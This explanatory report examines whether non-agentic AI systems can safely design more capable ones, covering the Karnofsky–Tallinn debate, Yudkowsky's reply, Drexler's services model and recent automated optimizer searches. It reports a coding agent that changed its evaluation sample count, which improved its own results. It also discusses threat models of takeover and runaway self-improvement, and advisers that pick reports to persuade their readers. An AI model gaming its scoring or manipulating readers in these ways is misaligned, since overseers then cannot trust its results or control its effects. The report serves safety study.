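# Using non-agentic AI systems to design more capable AI systems: feasibility, incentives and safety

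## What is a non-agentic AI system, and what does it mean for one to design another?

A non-agentic AI system produces answers, predictions or designs but does not pursue goals or act on its own outputs. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to achieve a goal. Much of the concern about people losing control of AI is about agents, so some researchers have proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from non-agentic systems instead. These benefits could include help with AI research, where people would ask the system how to build a more capable one and then decide what to do with the answer. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, debated this idea in 2011, when using AI to build AI was still hypothetical, but AI systems now do a growing share of that work.

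### What makes a system an agent

Many real systems fall between those two definitions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Two of these are intelligence and affordances. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, which determine how much it can change the world. The paper gives the extreme example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

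Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier is not goal-directed if its training score depends only on the probability it gave to the right labels. But if a programmer doubles the penalty for errors on one label, the classifier gains a preference that did not come from the data, which Bengio and colleagues count as a small amount of goal-directedness.

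Bengio and colleagues argue that the serious loss-of-control dangers require all three properties together, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. But it is difficult to remove a property completely. They note that even an AI on a sealed computer keeps some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. Their proposed question-answering system, Scientist AI, therefore aims both to eliminate goals and to narrow affordances.

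In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide agency differently, looking at the complexity of a system's goals and at its generality, which they also treat as matters of degree. Their definition, as restated in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), includes limited external control. By that definition, a model becomes more of an agent when its supervisor exercises less control over it, even if the model itself does not change.

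Four familiar systems show how the three properties come apart.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | High at one task | Displays a route | A fixed score for routes |
| Pretrained language model | Broad | Produces text | None from training |
| Chatbot | Broad | Produces text that a person reads and may act on | Some, from tuning |
| Coding agent | Broad | Edits files, runs programs, starts experiments | Pursues an assigned goal over many steps |

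Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) uses the route planner Google Maps as an example of what he named tool AI, a system that scores options and shows them to a person, who decides. Google Maps compares routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. Karnofsky held that it does not try to maximize any utility. Under the stricter test of Bengio and colleagues, its scoring rule might count as a faint preference because it ranks short trips above long ones, but the planner does nothing to bring about the short trip.

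A pretrained language model has learned only to predict how human text continues. It is therefore a predictor, a model trained only to give the probability of statements or events. Bengio and colleagues class it as not goal-directed, but add that if someone writes a goal into the prompt, the model will produce what a person with that goal would probably have written. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, which typically makes it somewhat more goal-directed. To make a coding agent, they also add an outer loop (some authors call it a scaffold), which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and uses its outputs. In a coding agent, the loop runs the commands that the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

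A coding agent may have nearly the same breadth of knowledge as the pretrained model it is built on. They differ in tuning and in the code around the model, so "non-agentic" usually describes the whole system rather than the network alone. The older term "oracle" covers any AI limited to answering questions, even if it has internal goals, whereas a tool AI by definition has none.

People now use the leading models of 2026 as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, describes a model to which users can delegate tasks, including installing and testing software autonomously. Developers therefore have to choose to make a system non-agentic, which was the default a few years ago.

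### What designing an AI system involves

Before training an AI system, its designer has to choose the architecture (the layout of the network), the training objective (the quantity that training increases or decreases), the data, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). The designer also has to write the code that implements these choices. The next steps are to run experiments, usually on small versions first, and evaluate the results.

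*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running experiments, and analyzing results. All but running experiments are largely thinking. A system could answer a question with an architecture, an objective, a list of hyperparameters, draft code, a plan for an experiment or an interpretation of its results. Training a network requires a computer to execute something, as do debugging code against real hardware, generating artificial training data and measuring how well a finished model performs. Monitoring a large training run requires both judgment and intervention on the spot.

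Good reasoning can replace some experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A laboratory with such a predictor could skip many failed experiments. AI also has more difficulty choosing goals than running experiments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose.

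### One problem, three arrangements

Finding a better optimizer shows how thinking and running fit together. The weights of a neural network are the numbers that determine its behavior, and training adjusts them in a great many small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of data and calculates the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, write its general form as

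θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜUₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, ηₜ for the learning rate and Uₜ for the update. Optimizers differ in how they compute Uₜ. The simplest uses the gradient itself. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, which costs two extra numbers per weight. Muon, published in 2024, keeps one extra number per weight; it treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that it is equally strong in all of the matrix's directions. A better rule gets a better model out of the same computing budget, so an improved optimizer feeds directly into capability.

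Nobody can yet judge a new optimizer just by reading it. Its update rule interacts with noisy gradients, accumulated history and rounding errors, and Li and colleagues point out that small design changes can substantially alter training stability. Small trials provide only limited evidence. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, cautions that a rule discovered on small models may not transfer to full-scale training. A person or a system therefore has to run the candidates, and the three arrangements differ in who or what does this.

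In the advice arrangement, a person carries out the model's suggestions. For example, a researcher describes Muon to a chatbot and asks how to improve it. The chatbot suggests rescaling the rows of the matrix before Muon evens it out. The researcher writes the code, trains a small network overnight, reports the result and asks again. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) calls this using AI as a "consultant" and adds a "typist" level, at which the model writes the code but does not execute it. At both levels a person has to run every candidate, so they can refuse any of them, but this also limits how many can be tried.

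In a fixed loop, an outer loop written by people tests the suggestions. It needs an evaluator, a program or test that scores each proposed design automatically. Such a loop does not even need a language model, as Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, demonstrated at Google. Their loop worked as follows:

1. Start with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a short program.
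2. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
3. Insert, delete or alter one statement in the copy, at random.
4. Train a small network with the result, for at most 20 minutes on one chip, and record the score.
5. Add the new program to the population, drop the oldest, and repeat.

Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, since most of the rest duplicated earlier ones. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. Many of the best programs did well on the small tasks but worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues added rounds of testing on bigger models and simplified the most promising program. The result was Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each entry in its update and needs less memory than AdamW. Google has used Lion in its search advertising system.

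Li and colleagues replaced the random changes with language models. One model proposes a hypothesis, and another writes candidate optimizers in a restricted programming language. A compiler rejects the invalid candidates, training runs score the rest, and a third model reviews the results before the next round. The best optimizer they found beat Muon by about 0.57% on a network with 1.1 billion parameters (0.7984 bits per byte against 0.8029, a measure of prediction error on unseen text). They call the four language-model roles "agents", but under the definitions used here the system is mostly a fixed loop, because the researchers wrote the order of the steps, the scoring and the stopping rule. It is slightly agentic in that the reviewing model can trigger a small extension of the language in which candidates are written.

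In the agent arrangement, the AI chooses what to try next. Zimmer and colleagues, at the Zuse Institute Berlin, gave a coding agent the open question of whether Muon, which needs half the extra memory of AdamW, could be improved by using the spare half. The agent had a benchmark (a network of 124 million parameters), a set of processors and written rules of good practice, such as changing one variable per experiment. It worked for over twenty hours without human intervention and documented more than 40 experiments. It found that rescaling before the evening-out step improved perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by about 3%. Adding weight decay, a standard technique that slightly shrinks the weights at every step, gained another 2%. The agent also tried something outside the question and got nearly the whole gain without using the spare memory. Zimmer and colleagues do not claim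 that the method is new, and the agent itself found several recent papers with similar ideas.

These results do not show whether the loop or the agent performs better. Percentage gains in bits per byte and perplexity are not directly comparable, because only bits per byte is logarithmic. At four to five bytes per word fragment, the gain that Li and colleagues report is roughly 1.5% in perplexity. The Berlin figure of 5% includes the 2% from weight decay, which the benchmark's version of Muon lacked. The models and the data also differ.

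The agent clearly has more freedom than a fixed loop, which has no step at which it could build experiments of its own. *Prime Agent* (2026) reproduces examples of agents doing this in a contest to train a small language model quickly, working outside the contest's training script. One, running the model Kimi K3, wrote a separate search for better coefficients for the central calculation in Muon. Another, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, built a miniature imitation of the training problem to test ideas on.

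An agent with this freedom can also change how its work is scored. In earlier trials, Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent change the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which also improved its results, and they wrote a rule against it. By contrast, the language models in Li and colleagues' loop submit text to a fixed compiler and evaluator and have no access to either.

### Self-rewriting, successors and assistance

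People use "self-improvement" for quite different processes. The oldest idea is a program that rewrites itself. Karnofsky reported in 2012 that many people he spoke to expected general AI to come from "an AI rewriting its own source code", though he did not. This idea fits current systems poorly. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which a training process sets, and no one knows how to improve billions of weights by editing them one at a time. A new training run usually produces a separate system, and the old one still exists.

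The more realistic case is an AI system helping to design or train a new one, called its successor. If each successor then builds a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a partial case, in which OpenAI had Sol carry out the later stages of Luna's training from a short prompt. An OpenAI employee later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training, and that Sol had to adapt it and run the job. He estimated that this saved two researchers about two extra weeks of work. Sol did not alter itself, and Luna was a smaller related model, not a more capable successor.

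In most cases today, people improve AI with AI's help. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while people still set the direction. This kind of help requires neither self-modification nor an agent, so a chatbot can provide it by suggesting a better optimizer. The gains do not compound automatically. The program that found the Lion optimizer did not become better at searching as a result. When a language model designs an optimizer, the gains compound only if its developers use the optimizer to train the next model and then use that model for the next design.

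## How did the dispute begin, and what did each side claim?

The dispute grew out of a question about charitable giving. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit (today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute wanted the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task at least as well as people, to be "friendly", with goals compatible with human welfare. According to Karnofsky's notes on the interview (2011), one of its main research questions was how to build a system that can keep modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal. Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AGI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that this work would help. He decided to talk to Tallinn after the staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area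 looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on May 10 and exchanged emails until June 24. GiveWell later published the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" were clear enough concepts to apply to whatever AI people eventually built. Tallinn thought the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster was at least 10%, so he preferred imperfect preparation to none.

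Later in the call Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its builders can have it report the results instead of acting on them, a point pursued further in the emails. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might do harm, for example if the system took over ever more matter and energy to work out or check an answer. He thought side effects would be especially hard to rule out in a system that could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky replied that the institute's work then depended on assuming both that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful too fast for people to react, and that it would come from a computer rewriting itself.

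### Three scenarios and a "master program"

Karnofsky's counterexample was arithmetic. Once people knew how to mechanize it, computers far surpassed them almost overnight, without any self-rewriting. Prediction might go the same way, if people discovered a good procedure for turning data into predictions and ran it on fast hardware. Tallinn had not considered this possibility. After a day's thought he distinguished three scenarios for such a "limited oracle":

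1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then not really more powerful than its creators, and there is no takeoff.
2. The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes them, becoming more powerful each time.
3. The oracle could work out improvements to itself but does not make them, either because it has no drive to or because some safeguard prevents it.

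Tallinn considered an oracle that merely refrains from improving itself unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it and carries out the answers. His example was a program that keeps requesting the best data packets to send over the internet in order to minimize atmospheric oxygen. A master program could also request improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would start the runaway process anyway. In current terms, the master program is an outer loop, and Tallinn claimed that a very simple one can turn a predictor into an agent.

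Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be "an enormously dangerous entity", but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world than about a badly chosen master program. This difference mattered for the funding question because a greedy or malicious owner would not use research on friendliness, and a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from others would not need it.

Tallinn also thought that self-improvement was the more likely route to AGI, because developers could use early versions to build later ones, just as programmers use a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to compile its own code. Karnofsky objected that a self-improving program needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one. A chess program can test changes by playing against itself under known rules. For general intelligence, he argued, the program would need either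 a perfect simulation of the real world to practice in or a formal account of what intelligence is, and people who had such an account could build the AGI themselves.

Karnofsky's argument about evaluating candidates has partly failed. The optimizer searches described earlier scored candidates with short training runs, which require neither a theory of intelligence nor a simulated world. But such a score measures only one component on one kind of task, so his doubt still applies to changes whose benefits are harder to measure.

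### The pseudocode, line by line

On May 18 Karnofsky wrote out the program he had in mind, which the two men called "Google Maps AGI" or GMAGI. With the names changed to plainer ones, it runs as follows:

```
score = make_scoring_rule(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best_score = score(outcome)
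        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

- `make_scoring_rule` turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how well it meets the request. Karnofsky assumed only a human level of skill at understanding what a speaker wants.
- The `for` line goes through a fixed list of possible actions.
- `predict` takes one action and a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process, and returns the likely outcome. Karnofsky pictured it as the human method of prediction on better hardware. He thought it was the only function that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.
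- The `if` block scores the outcome and remembers the action if it is the best so far.
- `report` displays the winning action, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The user can then add constraints and run the program again.

No line of the code carries out the action. Suppose the user asks for a better AI system design. Each "action" would be a possible design, `predict` would estimate how capable the resulting system would be, and `report` would display the best one. People would then have to decide whether to build it. This is the advice arrangement, except that one very strong prediction function replaces all the experiments.

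Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn named the prediction function, and later called it "a rug" under which the definition of GMAGI had swept every potential problem. He had already proposed asking designers of supposedly safe oracles what their system would do with an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP, and what would guarantee that its efforts to answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that comparing possible actions requires estimating their consequences without performing them, as people do all the time. He saw prediction as a formula applied to digital inputs, with no obvious way for the computer to interfere in the world.

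A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), pointed out that `predict` in Karnofsky's pseudocode could estimate what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the computer displayed it. These outcomes can differ because a report affects whoever reads it. Another LessWrong reader, commenting on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), argued that a system that predicts the consequences of giving each answer and picks the best is already a full agent, since its answers are its actions. The pseudocode does not specify whether `predict` estimates the effects of carrying out an action or of displaying it, and its safety depends partly on that choice.

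### Tallinn's four questions

On May 25 Tallinn put four questions to Karnofsky, who answered the next day.

| Tallinn's question | Karnofsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Must GMAGI contain a full oracle to count as an AGI? | GMAGI is itself a form of oracle. |
| Is it trivial to make GMAGI act by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximize something? | "Probably though not definitely." A program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. |
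| Is requesting improvements to its own code the obvious way to make it more powerful, and the easiest gain for a developer unconcerned with safety? | "Maybe" to the first part, "probably not" to the second. |
| Would rival owners feel pressure to improve their system's predictions, to stop it idling while it waits for people, and to sabotage competitors? | Yes, especially sabotage, but the first reckless owner would probably win with or without self-modification. |

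Most of the later emails were about the question on code improvements. Karnofsky thought that a GMAGI could easily be intelligent enough to design superweapons or cure every disease but still be unable to identify changes to its algorithm that would improve prediction in every domain. Its owner would therefore try the weapons or the cures first. Even if self-improvement were possible, an owner with a week's lead over everyone else might skip it as an unnecessary danger. This argument depends on the order in which AI systems gain these abilities, and in 2011 Karnofsky had only intuition to support his view of that order.

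Karnofsky also doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to improve intelligence. Evolution had developed the human method of prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and a GMAGI would not have that option. Tallinn gave four reasons to expect easy improvements anyway: human cognition is recent and probably far from optimal, evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than good thinking, and a non-human mind would have different strengths. Karnofsky accepted the points about recency and materials. The other two did not persuade him, because he was imagining that people had already extracted a "pure" form of the human method and put it on a computer. He ended up assigning substantial probability both to a GMAGI that could improve its algorithm efficiently and to one that could not.

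His account of where the algorithm would come from has not held up, because developers obtained broadly capable language models by training networks on text, without first working out how people predict. His more general claim, that improvement takes a lot of experiment as well as thought, does not depend on that account.

Karnofsky's last argument was about how owners would behave. Tallinn expected AGI teams to use an early system as a programmer, because software teams are always looking for programming talent. He added that the system could program another AGI instead of rewriting itself. Karnofsky said he would bet on teams using a budding AGI in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for improvements to itself and considering the suggestions, or building specialized systems to run loops that improved particular parts of the process. He thought they were unlikely to give it an open-ended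 task and full authority to intervene in the world.

By late June, both men expected people to use a non-agentic system to design better AI, but they disagreed about whether developers would stop there. Karnofsky had described how he would do it if he were unscrupulous. He would modify the prediction function and calculate a plan. If the plan was fast and certain enough, he would stop and display it, and otherwise he would modify the function again. He wrote that the last thing he would want was to let the system change itself beyond recognition and take its own actions, especially if he knew the institute's arguments about the danger.

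### Where the exchange ended

On June 22 Tallinn listed what Karnofsky would have to show before GMAGI could count against the institute's work: that the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be a GMAGI, that people were very unlikely to use it to create another kind of AGI, that its predictions would have no side effects, and that no significant part of the institute's work would apply to it. Karnofsky disagreed about who had the burden of proof. He argued that almost all existing software makes predictions and suggestions for people to use, so others should explain why AGI would be different.

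Two days later Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that, barring disasters, the first AGI would be a GMAGI, it would have no side effects, and people would not use it to create another class of AGI. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position but might be "close enough for our purposes for now". Tallinn himself put the probability of all three below 10%, simply because so many conditions had to hold, and probably below 1% after considering further evidence.

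The gap is smaller than it looks. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, a joint probability of 99% requires about 99.7% for each, while 10% requires about 46% for each. Someone who gives each condition about even odds is therefore close to Tallinn's first figure. Karnofsky's clarifications narrow the gap further. He wrote that GMAGI accounted for "most" of the probability he gave to AGI scenarios, which is a weaker claim than 99%. He also considered all those scenarios together less likely than two alternatives, which were that narrow AI would make the institute's work irrelevant before AGI arrived and that the whole framework was wrong. On the number of conditions, he pointed out that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long conjunction, and said that the scenario in which the institute's work was useful looked like one to him.

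Karnofsky concluded that the disagreement was more about philosophy and how people would probably use AI than about computer science. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reproduces the takeaways in which he wrote this.

### A self-improvement process that stops

In May 2012 Karnofsky returned to the subject in a long critique of the institute. He argued that a tool and an agent both calculate which action is best, and differ only in whether the program then reports the action or executes it. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could choose the version that only reports.

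He then addressed the objection that self-improvement would inevitably produce an agent. He argued that a tool could go through a powerful self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produced a new tool. For example, the owner might allow ten rounds. In each round, the current tool proposes a better prediction function, and ordinary code installs it and starts the next round. After the tenth round the process stops, and the owner has a stronger program that still only reports its results.

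This is a fixed loop in this report's terms, and it is a counterexample to the claim that self-improvement logically requires an agent. It does not establish that the tenth version is safe. Karnofsky did not say whether people would inspect each version, and a limit on the number of rounds does not control what changes during them. He repeated his view that software capable of such improvement would probably already be a strong AGI when used as a tool, and noted that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far.

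Another objection was that a tool would have to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. Once people had seen that certain steps worked as intended, they could let the tool skip review of those steps, one domain at a time. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the owner of a successful tool would gradually allow it to do more without review. A further objection was that a race for power would lead people to build agents. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore friendliness theory.

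### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He allowed that the proposal might be right, but his main complaint was that the pseudocode left out everything difficult. It contains four "magical" components, meaning parts that nobody has said how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans, and one that explains them.

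He began with the search for plans, because no computer can go through every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky suggested that a designer would start from a standard method such as A* search, which explores places in order of

f = g + w·h

where g is the length of the route so far, h is an estimate of the distance still to go, and w is a weight. If w is 1 and h is never too high, the method finds the shortest route. A larger w usually makes the search faster, but the route may then be up to w times as long as the shortest. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as on the goal. For problems much harder than route planning, the user gets whichever good plan the system happens to find easiest to invent, and nothing in the user's request determines which one that will be.

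Good answers may also take research. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. The brain's native planning ability could not have done this alone, however fast it ran, so people had to understand the structure of the problem and write programs that used a better method. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

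This example is the most direct challenge to Karnofsky's view that a GMAGI could be enormously useful without being able to improve AI. If finding the best answers requires inventing new algorithms, a system that can find them will tend to be able to improve AI too. But one puzzle doesn't show how common such cases are, and a system might do excellent medical research without being good at designing prediction algorithms. Yudkowsky himself noted that people solved the cube without modifying themselves.

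Explaining a plan is a separate problem. If a user wants to know why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Requiring users to understand the plan does not solve this, because the system then selects explanations for their effect on people. If the score depends only on how good the outcome is, a false report could score highest by leading its reader to act in the right way.

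In AI design, people can partly get around this by testing designs they do not understand. But a test covers only what they measure, so it can establish that a design performs better without ruling out hidden faults.

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a more formal version based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no procedure for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI combines a huge range of programs that predict sensory data, and that nobody knows what their internal representations refer to. He also argued that a readable list of effects has to leave most of them out, so the system would have to select the ones people care about. Otherwise it might recommend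 a plan for freeing up computer storage without mentioning that the plan would overwrite everyone's music.

Karnofsky answered that he could not read Google Maps' internal calculations either, yet he could understand its suggestion by looking at the route map. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said it was hard to find the reason for any one recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that the people who built it had good tools for understanding it, but neither man had evidence on that point.

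Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally advises people rather than acting on its own. Computers allocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In his view, developers keep a person in the process only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which they usually do not.

### Which claims evidence can test

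Karnofsky attributed the disagreement to philosophy and to intuitions about how people behave. But many of the claims are predictions, and the behavior of AI systems and their developers can provide evidence for or against them.

| Empirical claim | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely useful before it can improve AI | Karnofsky | The order in which the two abilities appear |
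| Improving general intelligence may take long trial and error | Karnofsky | How many experiments AI-designed improvements need |
| Developers will not give AI open-ended authority to act | Karnofsky | The access and tasks that companies give their systems |
| Competition pushes owners to stop their systems waiting for people | Tallinn | How companies behave under competition |
| A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent | Tallinn | What the same model does with and without an outer loop |
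| People often cannot follow why an AI's plan is good | Yudkowsky | Attempts to explain real systems' outputs |

Other parts of the dispute can't be tested this way. Whether a program that selects reports for their effects "has a goal" depends partly on definitions, and no experiment can determine who had the burden of proof in 2011.

Karnofsky later changed his mind because of technical developments. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful behavior) might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, also seemed to him to make it extremely hard to see how an algorithm reached its results. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.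 He still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

The first widely used language models turned out to be closer to his tools than to the institute's agents. A LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), credited him with partly foreseeing this, but observed that developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could because there was money to be made.

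## Can AI research be automated without an agent in charge?

Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about one powerful program and what its owner might do with it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, looked instead at how research is done. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI research consists of many separate tasks and that a separate system can automate each one. AI could then improve AI very quickly, without any system that modifies itself or runs the whole process.

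### Research as a set of services

Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he used translation as an example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another.

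His argument for automation assumes that progress in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so progress will automate them too. The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't show how long this will take or which parts will come last.

The tasks he lists are developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. He points out that they are only loosely connected and that none requires competence at everything. Suppose one service finds a better optimizer, another finds a better architecture, and a third writes faster code for the chips. Developers use all three results to train the next version of each service, so every service improves without altering itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this idea as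 a diagram in which each service has its own decision and short-term goal, and one service's output can be another's input.

When Drexler wrote, researchers had already automated part of this work with search programs that found good architectures, optimizers and hyperparameters. These programs ran fixed loops, and people had to define what each one searched through. Drexler expected that defining the search would depend on human insight for some time.

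Drexler calls automated research the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's term for machines designing ever better machines. He argues that an agent able to improve itself would have to contain everything that AI research requires, so building one would take all the same work, plus the work of integrating the parts and making them autonomous. He also notes that in the usual story of a runaway AI, the system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers would already have weaker versions of the system, and the obvious use for them would be to speed up the research under way.

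Drexler counts a self-driving car as both an agent and a service, and he expects AI research to produce many agents for particular jobs. But he claims that the research process itself does not need a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals.

### The safety claims

Drexler separates developing a system from using it. Each released version can be fixed software that people test before release and later replace. He also expects competition for efficiency to keep services on task, because a component under pressure to save computation will have none to spare for other aims, such as planning world domination. Independent services can also check each other's work.

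Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. Participation means doing some of the work inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of new components, and intervening if something looks dangerous. He argues that because guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, people could keep doing both without slowing basic research. He adds that algorithms and training methods need not affect the world directly until someone builds an application with them.

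This is the weakest part of his case. A fault in a training method can pass into every system that developers train with it, including the systems that evaluate the next method. Monitors outside the loop can catch only what they measure, and in a fast loop much may change before they check. Research itself also involves taking actions. In the trials by Zimmer and colleagues, the coding agent changed the number of evaluation samples in the middle of an experiment, long before anyone built an application.

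Drexler has a better answer to the worry that an adviser will choose its reports for their effect on the reader, which is to train it on the value of a plan *given that the client follows it*. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if the client follows it, and the client has a 50% chance of doing so. Another is worth 8, with a 90% chance. An adviser trained to produce results multiplies the two numbers and recommends the worse plan (7.2 against 5). It can also do better by becoming more persuasive. An adviser trained Drexler's way recommends the better plan and gains nothing from persuasion. This works only if developers can score the outcomes of advice. Chatbot training instead relies partly on what human raters prefer, which rewards persuasive answers. Drexler also warns that competition may favor advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

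He also acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous one. He expects people to create a general agent unless someone actively prevents it. He also thinks that services feeding into one another might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Does research divide into services?

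Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he doubted that complex work can be divided neatly among services. While writing his criticism, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service that understood ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. Choosing an experiment in AI research seems similar, because the choice depends on what all the earlier results have made more or less likely.

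Ngo did not deny that a capable AI might have parts, but he argued that people would have to specify, or at least understand, what each part did and how it communicated with the others. He added that such designs usually perform worse than those found through training. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing. Shah expected services to come first, because structured methods work sooner and with less computing power, but thought a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

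Shah also questioned the clean separation between learning and use. A system with fixed weights can still learn while in use if it can write to an external memory. A coding agent that keeps notes on its experiments does this today.

The service that coordinates the others may be the hardest to keep bounded. Ngo argued that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans. If the coordinator had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about whether that design could compete. The coordinator is a person in the advice arrangement, ordinary code in the fixed-loop arrangement and an AI in the agent arrangement.

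In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why limits on a service would limit what it proposes. Someone might ask a bounded planning service for a way to cure cancer, skip the step that makes the plan readable, and feed the plan straight to a machine. The planner's time limit would not prevent a plan that kills people. Shah agreed that harmful intermediate goals could appear in the plan even if the planner had none. He felt this would be easier to fix, but said he could not really explain why.

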